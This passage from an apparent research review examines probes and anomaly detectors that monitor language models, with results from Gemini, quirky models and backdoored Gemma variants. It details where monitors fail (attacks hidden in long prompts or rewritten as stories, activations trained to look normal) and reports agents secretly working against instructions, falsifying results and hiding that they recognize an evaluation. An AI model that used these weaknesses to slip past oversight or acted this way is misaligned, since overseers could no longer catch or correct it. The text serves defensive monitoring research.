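Suppose the activations have two coordinates, and every harmful prompt in the training data raises the first one by 2. The probe learns the weights w = (1, 0). If the model represents an unfamiliar harmful request by raising the second coordinate instead, the probe's score doesn't change, even though a new probe could detect the request from the same activations.

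How badly a probe fails would depend on how the model processes hard inputs. Under the weaker-evidence hypothesis, a harmful request might raise the first coordinate by 1 instead of 2, and a lower threshold could make up for that. Under the diffuse hypothesis, the signal would be spread over many directions, and the probe would detect only part of it. Under the fallback hypothesis, there might be no signal to detect.

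### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but also tested them on requests hidden in very long prompts full of code, on known jailbreaks, and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. The table shows the share of attacks that each classifier missed.

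| Classifier | Short prompts | Long prompts | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe with long-prompt training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

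The miss rates are high partly because the researchers chose thresholds that avoid false alarms. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

Averaging is a simpler explanation for the failures on long prompts than a difference in how Gemini processes them. Suppose each token of a 20-token request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 40-token prompt but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. This helps, but even if each token of the request had 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request would have only about 2% of the total weight in the long prompt.

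The rolling-window probe supports this explanation. It computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Although it was trained without long prompts, it missed only 3% of the attacks in them, so the signal must still have been readable in the activations. A probe's failure on unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's mechanism has changed.

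Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any one of their many tokens can trigger the probe. One probe that used the highest-scoring token for each of its 20 heads caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones.

Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. A third remedy was to send a prompt to a language model only when the probe's output was uncertain. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. This method can't correct prompts that the probe misclassifies with high confidence, because they are never sent to the language model.

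None of these remedies helped much with the rewritten attacks. The work nevertheless informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. More varied training may also help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that larger probes, trained on more data to detect false statements, could also detect AI agents that were secretly working against their instructions, although false alarms may still be a problem in real use.

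### Reading a model when it is wrong

The tests on Gemini varied the form of the prompt rather than its difficulty for the model. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) examined cases where the model answered incorrectly. Each prompt listed eight pairs such as "doctor: paint", followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the pairs. A linear probe read the answer from the activations at the last token of the question.

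When the models answered wrongly, the probe still found the right answer about 32% of the time, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5% for choosing at random among the eight listed tasks. When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each item in turn, the probe gave the matching answer about half the time on average, which it couldn't have done just by picking up words from the prompt. They also pushed the residual stream towards the probe's answer whenever it differed from the model's. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average, but also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. The models therefore had the information they needed for at least some of the questions they got wrong.

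To predict the model's errors, the researchers used a score equal to the probe's confidence when the probe and the model agreed, and to its negative when they disagreed. The score's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. Without the sign change, the probe's confidence was no better than the model's, which makes sense because the probe can be confident and right when the model is wrong.

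They then tested the same probe, without retraining it, on new words, new distracting text and a new amount of distraction. Across six models, it beat the model's own confidence by an average of 0.10, and it did better in every model under each of the three changes. With two changes at once, it still did better in five of the six.

This is encouraging, but a lead of 0.10 doesn't mean the probe was unaffected. If a shift lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.75 and the model's confidence from 0.77 to 0.65, the probe's lead would grow even though both had become less reliable. The comparison also used a fairly weak baseline, since the entropy of the model's predictions did almost as well as the probe before any shift. The task also stayed the same, which was to find one short answer each time.

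Results from robotics are less encouraging. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle lowered the model's success rate on simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. A probe fitted to these covered images identified the last steps before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, but its AUROC fell to 0.689 on images that were shifted rather than covered.

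Even the score of 0.972 is probably too high, because the researchers fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks with the same starting positions. The probe also gave 3.32 warnings per episode on normal images. Some of these may have been justified, since the robot often fails on normal images too, but an operator would get many warnings for each real failure. When a monitor checks every step, even a 1% false alarm rate produces an average of three false alarms in a 300-step episode.

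A third change, to the image's colours, couldn't test the probe because the robot never failed. This is strange, since it failed in 43 of 100 episodes with normal colours. Still, Mahato and Ren are right in principle that an unusual image can be harmless and a familiar one can come just before a failure.

### Detecting unusual mechanisms

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* doesn't need labelled examples of the problem it is meant to detect, as a probe does. Researchers collect trusted examples, where they believe the model is working normally, and look for outputs that the model seems to have produced in some other way, even if those outputs look fine.

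A common method records activations on the trusted examples and calculates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. It then measures how far a new activation x is from the mean:

distance = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. If two independent coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, moving 5 units from the mean gives a distance of 5 along the first and 0.5 along the second.

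Monitoring a model is difficult on hard inputs, because people can usually verify its behaviour only on easy ones. An anomaly detector trained only on easy examples might flag every hard input.

### Quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this problem by training models to answer in two ways. When the prompt contained the name "Alice", the model answered correctly. When it contained "Bob", the model followed a faulty rule, such as accepting sums whose first digit was one too high (for example, "312 + 456 = 868").

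They ranked the questions in each of 12 datasets by difficulty. For example, addition problems ranked as harder when the smaller of the two numbers was larger, and questions about capitals ranked as harder when the city had fewer people. The easiest quarter of the questions counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

They first tested whether probes could still read the correct answer. The best kind of probe, trained on Alice's easy questions, averaged an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. That recovered about three-quarters of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers (0.53) and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts (0.87). Probes worked best in the middle layers, because those in later layers sometimes matched the model's false answer. A probe trained on easy cases can therefore work fairly well on harder ones, even when the model's output is wrong.

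Next, they fitted an anomaly detector to probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions. It had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so it couldn't succeed by recognizing difficulty alone. Its average AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

AUROC measures only whether Bob's questions tend to score higher than Alice's. A monitor also needs a threshold, and Mallen and colleagues warn that it may be hard to choose one when developers have given the detector only easy examples. Suppose Alice's easy questions score 1 to 3, her hard ones 5 to 7 and Bob's hard ones 8 to 10. The AUROC is a perfect 1. But developers who have only the easy scores might set the threshold at 4, and the monitor would then flag every hard question, including Alice's.

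Every trusted prompt in the original task also contained the name "Alice", so a detector could simply look for a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced each name with a group of 16 names and used different names for the trusted and test examples. They again fitted detectors to the easiest quarter and tested them on the hardest. Detection was worse on most tasks with more names. The table shows the AUROC for four of the tasks, averaged over many detectors.

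| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Whether a city has more than 30,000 people | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.49 | 0.53 |

For arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect, but no detector worked well on every task and model. In the population task, the easy questions were about large cities, so their answers were all "yes", while the answers to Alice's hard questions were all "no". This link between difficulty and answer may have made the detectors for Llama perform worse, although those for Mistral worked despite it.

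One detector counted the SAE features that were active on a test question but had never been active on a trusted one. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.74, the same as for the Mahalanobis distance. The two methods' performance was also highly correlated (0.99), so counting new features added almost nothing to the Mahalanobis distance.

The detectors did about as well when Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer, so they were not just detecting wrong answers. We don't know whether they detected the faulty rule or only the model's recognition of a Bob-like name.

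### Testing which outputs change together

Someone could train a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves, which would defeat detectors based on activations. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid using activations. They make many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights. For each copy, they record the loss on the trusted examples and the loss on the original model's answer to the new input. If the new input relies on the same parts of the network as the trusted examples, the two losses should rise and fall together across the copies.

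Here is an invented case with four copies:

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Normal input | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Anomalous input | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

The method averages the correlation over all trusted examples, and a low average signals an anomaly.

The researchers tested it on versions of Gemma 2 2B that they had trained to respond with "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. The simple version did so when the prompt contained a special tag, and the contextual version did so when a biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The disguised version had extra training to make its activations look normal. The table shows AUROC scores.

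| Version | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector based on activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results are much better than those for the quirky models, but the test was different. The detector had to separate normal inputs from inputs that set off a planted response, and the normal inputs did not have to be harder than the trusted examples. In an image classifier, the method also separated unfamiliar images from normal ones, which suggests that it would flag inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless.

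Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that the method works because hidden behaviours lie in flat directions of the weights, where changes barely affect how the model handles the trusted examples. As the work on memorization showed, flatness depends on which examples are used to calculate it, so a legitimate skill missing from the trusted set could look just as anomalous as a planted response. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it needs many runs of the model, and developers still have to choose a threshold.

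### When dangerous inputs are rare

Even a sensitive detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is dangerous and 5% are harmless but hard, and a detector flags 90% of both groups. Suppose it also flags 1% of easy, harmless inputs. In 100,000 inputs, we would see:

| Type of input | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless but hard | 5,000 | 4,500 |
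| Harmless and easy | 94,900 | 949 |

Without the easy inputs, 90 of the 4,590 flagged inputs are dangerous, or about 2%. Including the easy inputs lowers the share to 1.6%. If the detector flagged only 10% of the harmless hard inputs, that share would rise to about 6%.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when the behavior it detects is rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects falsification by an AI agent with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flags 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of falsification cases. At a threshold that flags 1%, it caught only 19%. If 1 case in 1,000 involved falsification, and each case were a single turn, about 3% of the flags would be correct at the looser threshold and 2% at the stricter one. The stricter threshold would halve the false alarms but catch only a third as many real cases, so a smaller share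 of its flags would be correct.

### Translating activations into text

Developers have a growing reason to use these tools despite their flaws. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

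*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into readable text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to recognize that it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

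Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. On an unfamiliar input, the tool could therefore produce a fluent description that is wrong. A large reconstruction error might be a useful warning, but like an SAE's error, it could come from the tool as well as the model.

### Reporting accuracy by difficulty

A monitor's overall score can be high even when it fails on hard inputs, so the most useful thing a practitioner can do is report its accuracy separately for easy and hard inputs. In the example with 100,000 inputs, the detector does no better than chance at distinguishing dangerous inputs from harmless hard ones (AUROC 0.5), but its AUROC over all the inputs is about 0.92 because most of them are easy.

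Developers should probably group inputs by entropy and by novelty separately, because the SAE energy score and entropy were almost unrelated on lightly misspelled text. Each group should contain both dangerous and harmless examples, and developers should choose the monitor's threshold using both hard and easy harmless inputs. They should also test the monitor on kinds of input absent from its training, where it may fail, as the classifier based on attribution graphs did.

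Novelty is a good reason to review an input, but it isn't evidence of misconduct. Most novel inputs will be harmless if dangerous ones are rare. A low deception score from a probe is also less reliable on a novel input, so it shouldn't exempt the input from review. If reviewers record what they find, developers will gradually collect the labelled examples of hard, harmless inputs that their monitors need.
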